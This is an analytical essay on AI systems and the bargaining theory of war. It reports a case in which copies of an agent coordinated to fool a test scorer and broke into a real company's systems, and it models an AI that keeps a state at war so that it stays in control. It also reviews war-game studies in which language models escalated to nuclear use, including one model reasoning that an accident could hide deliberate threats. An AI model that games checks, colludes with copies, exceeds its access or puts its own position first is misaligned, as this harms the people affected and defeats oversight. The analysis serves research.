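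This is good evidence that copies can organise themselves on a large scale without being told to, but much weaker evidence about whether they would stay united if their interests conflicted. A way to fool the scorer would have helped nearly every agent, and an agent lost little by sharing what it knew. When METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 in helping other agents or the group. A harder test would make the agents compete for a fixed supply of computing time.

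The 90% figure also covers only agents that had already found and used the message board, a small share of those OpenAI launched. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which could explain their behaviour. METR did not investigate this because it was outside the agreed scope. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and warns that the model may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

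The incident also shows why it is risky to assume that AI systems are rational. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes they needed to pass the test. They didn't simply submit the codes, because they had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained them. Much of their work over the following days, including the attack, was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up. A larger group of advisers normally helps a party catch its mistakes, but copies of an AI system that reason alike may all make the same mistake.

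### Who can make peace for a group

If A is a large group of agents, B needs to know whether anyone can make all of them keep an agreement. Suppose 700 agents agree to a truce, and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping it, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep it is only about 50%, so if a single attack would restart the war, the truce is about as likely to fail as to hold. Agents that are copies of one another would probably behave less independently. If they all respond to events in the same way, B can learn more by testing one of them, but if the truce fails, they may all attack at once.

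Like the rival factions in Powell's argument, a government and its AI system could also take their state into a war that the state as a whole would avoid. In the earlier example of two factions, war was worth 0.48 to the state, but its opponent would have conceded up to 0.68.

Now suppose an AI system controls the state's forces and values what the state holds only while it stays in control. The system expects a 50% chance of keeping its position after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. War is worth 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.432 to the system, and a settlement that gives the state a share x is worth 0.5x. The system so refuses any share below 0.864, far more than the opponent would concede.

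If the government could guarantee the system a 75% chance of staying in control after a settlement, the system would accept 0.576 and there would be no war. But once the settlement was in place, the government would need the system less and could break its promise.

The example assumes that the system cares about its position and can act on that concern. Governments can try to prevent this by testing copies of the system and rewriting its instructions, which they can't do with generals. However, an opponent has to predict both the system and the officials who can overrule it, and it can't learn anything about the officials by reading the system's program.

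### Preferences that make conflict cheap

The bargaining range exists because war leaves both sides with less of what they want. Spite weakens this reason for peace, because a spiteful side gains something from its opponent's losses. Let s be the value a side places on a loss to its opponent, compared with an equal gain for itself. If both sides are equally spiteful, the width of the range falls from cA + cB to

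(cA + cB) × (1 − s) / (1 + s)

Suppose war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. The range is 0.2 wide without spite and about 0.07 wide if s is 0.5. If s is 1, the range disappears, because each side cares only about the difference between the two payoffs and war lowers both by the same amount.

If only A is spiteful, the bargaining range has width (cA + cB) / (1 + s), so some settlement always remains. With even odds and s equal to 1, A would insist on at least 0.5 instead of 0.4, and B would still concede up to 0.6. An AI system that enjoyed harming people would therefore demand more from them, but it would not have to be at war with them as long as they did not also enjoy harming it.

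Spite that is too weak to cause war by itself can make other causes of war more dangerous. In the version of the first-strike game where attacking first raises a side's chance of winning to only 55%, any split that gives each side at least 0.45 is safe. If both sides have a spite of 0.5, each needs about 0.52 to hold back, so no split is safe.

An unforgiving system never makes peace again once it believes the other side has wronged it. This can deter deliberate attacks, because an opponent knows it would have no second chance, but it also means a false alarm can start a permanent war. If there is a 2% chance in each round that one side mistakes an innocent event for an attack, two unforgiving systems are more likely than not to be permanently at war within 35 rounds.

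Conflict can also do little harm to a system with ordinary preferences, if it has little left to lose. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident volunteered for risky experiments because they thought they had already failed their tasks. In the earlier example of a resolute or irresolute B, A risked war if it thought B was less than 60% likely to be resolute. If fighting itself did A no harm, perhaps because its owner was about to delete it anyway, A would risk war at any probability below 75%.

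Clifton and two co-authors suggested in 2022 that training AI systems by competition might select for preferences like these. Suppose two systems in training could split a prize evenly, but one starts a fight that leaves it with 0.4 and its opponent with 0.3. It ends up with less than it would have got by settling, but more than its opponent. A developer who keeps the winner of each pair will select for this behaviour, while one who keeps the systems with the highest average payoff across many opponents will select against it, unless starting fights also gets those systems better terms later.

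A 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros, which *AI Arms and Influence* summarises, shows how much success can depend on the opponents. Language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in its evolutionary tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative and did disastrously in hostile groups. Selection in a hostile group would remove systems that are too trusting. It need not favour spite, because a system that cooperates only with those that cooperate in return would also survive.

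### Language models in simulated crises

Early experiments raised the worry that language models would escalate too quickly. Rivera and co-authors reported in 2024 that several models tended to do so in simplified conflicts. That year, Lamparth and co-authors compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in how the scenario was presented affected them strongly.

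Payne's tournament used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides acted simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

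In 95% of the games, at least one side reached battlefield nuclear use or higher. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that a random accident in the simulation escalated to full war.

GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and its median peak of escalation was moving battlefield nuclear weapons forward. With one, it won six out of eight, and its median peak lay between threatening the opponent's cities and giving a final warning. If deadlines made no difference, a gap this wide in its win rate would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the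 effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

These results show escalation but do not isolate any of the bargaining model's causes of war, mainly because of how the game was scored. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory from the other, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the destruction did not count against the winner. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so peace created no surplus for them to share. The two sides also could not agree on a division of the territory. Proposing a ceasefire counted as a concession, so a side that proposed one would lose ground to an opponent who kept fighting.

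Several parts of the design resemble a cause of war, but each lacks the comparison that would make it a test.

| Part of the design | Cause it resembles | Why it does not isolate that cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear of a first strike** | Preemptive war | The prompt states that failing to strike first means certain destruction |
| **A rising and a declining power** | Preventive war | No matching game leaves out the shift in power |
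| **A race for minerals** | Indivisible stake | The prompt rules out sharing and also sets a deadline |
| **Secret accidents** | Private information | The same rule on accidents applies in every game |

The accidents come closest to private information, because they happened at random and only the affected side knew that the escalation was unintended. That side had reason to explain what had happened, but it could also mislead its opponent. In one case, Claude reasoned that its accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats, since the opponent would take both as part of a plan. This is the incentive to misrepresent that Fearon described, though a model's stated reasoning is weak evidence of what caused its choice.

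Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by having two models either agree on how to divide points or fight a war that destroys a fifth of them. They would change one thing at a time, such as whether each model knows the other's cost of war, or whether one model's chance of winning is about to rise. Tingley did much the same with students when he varied how likely the game was to continue. Models could play thousands of such games, but researchers would also have to establish that the models were trying to maximise their points.

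### Language models that read each other's programs

Experiments in which agents can read each other's programs match the theory more closely but resemble war less. Lin and colleagues give one agent's program to a language model, which writes the best reply it can, then improves it using the payoffs it earns and tests of whether the code runs. The other agent then does the same. Lin and colleagues report that this works in several standard coordination games and in a task where agents must cooperate to gather food on a grid. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first showing, also in 2025, that language models can read each other's code, at least approximately.

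In a coordination game, both players gain by understanding each other, so neither has much reason to deceive. The first-strike game would be harder for this method. Suppose B's program waits if it expects A's to wait, and otherwise strikes. A program that always waits is a best reply for A, because A gets 0.5 by waiting and 0.4 by striking. But B's best reply to that program is to always strike, which gets B 0.55, and A's best reply is then to strike as well. The agents would start at peace and end at war, although each read the other's code correctly at every step. To avoid this, A would have to choose a reply that also punishes an attack, even though it gets A no more against B's current program.

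### How much the simulations predict

There are good reasons to doubt that a simulated crisis predicts what a deployed system would do. Payne modelled his two states on the Cold War rivals and had the language models play their leaders. One leader was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk, which conflicts with the assumption that neither side loves risk. A language model that follows such a prompt well may escalate because it is playing the role. It may also recognise the crisis as a test. Developers have since released newer models, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates.

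Payne replies that a familiar setting lets the models use what they have learned about strategy. He is concerned about the advice and analysis that language models already provide to armed forces, and says no one proposes to let them make nuclear decisions. Each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. Payne argues that if the Cold War setting had determined the results, the models would have behaved alike and managed escalation carefully, as the real rivals did.

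The prompt cannot explain the differences between the three models, since all of them worked from the same material. But the prompt and the scoring could still have made all three more likely to escalate, so the high rate of nuclear use is weak evidence of how often such models would escalate under other rules.

GPT-5.2's change in behaviour is a more useful result, even if the deadline only partly caused it. Anyone who had tested the model only in the open-ended games would have judged it restrained, and two of its opponents made that mistake during the tournament. In the Hugging Face attack, agents that were also taking a test broke into a real company's systems, which weakens the sceptics' other argument, that behaviour in a test has no bearing on the real world.
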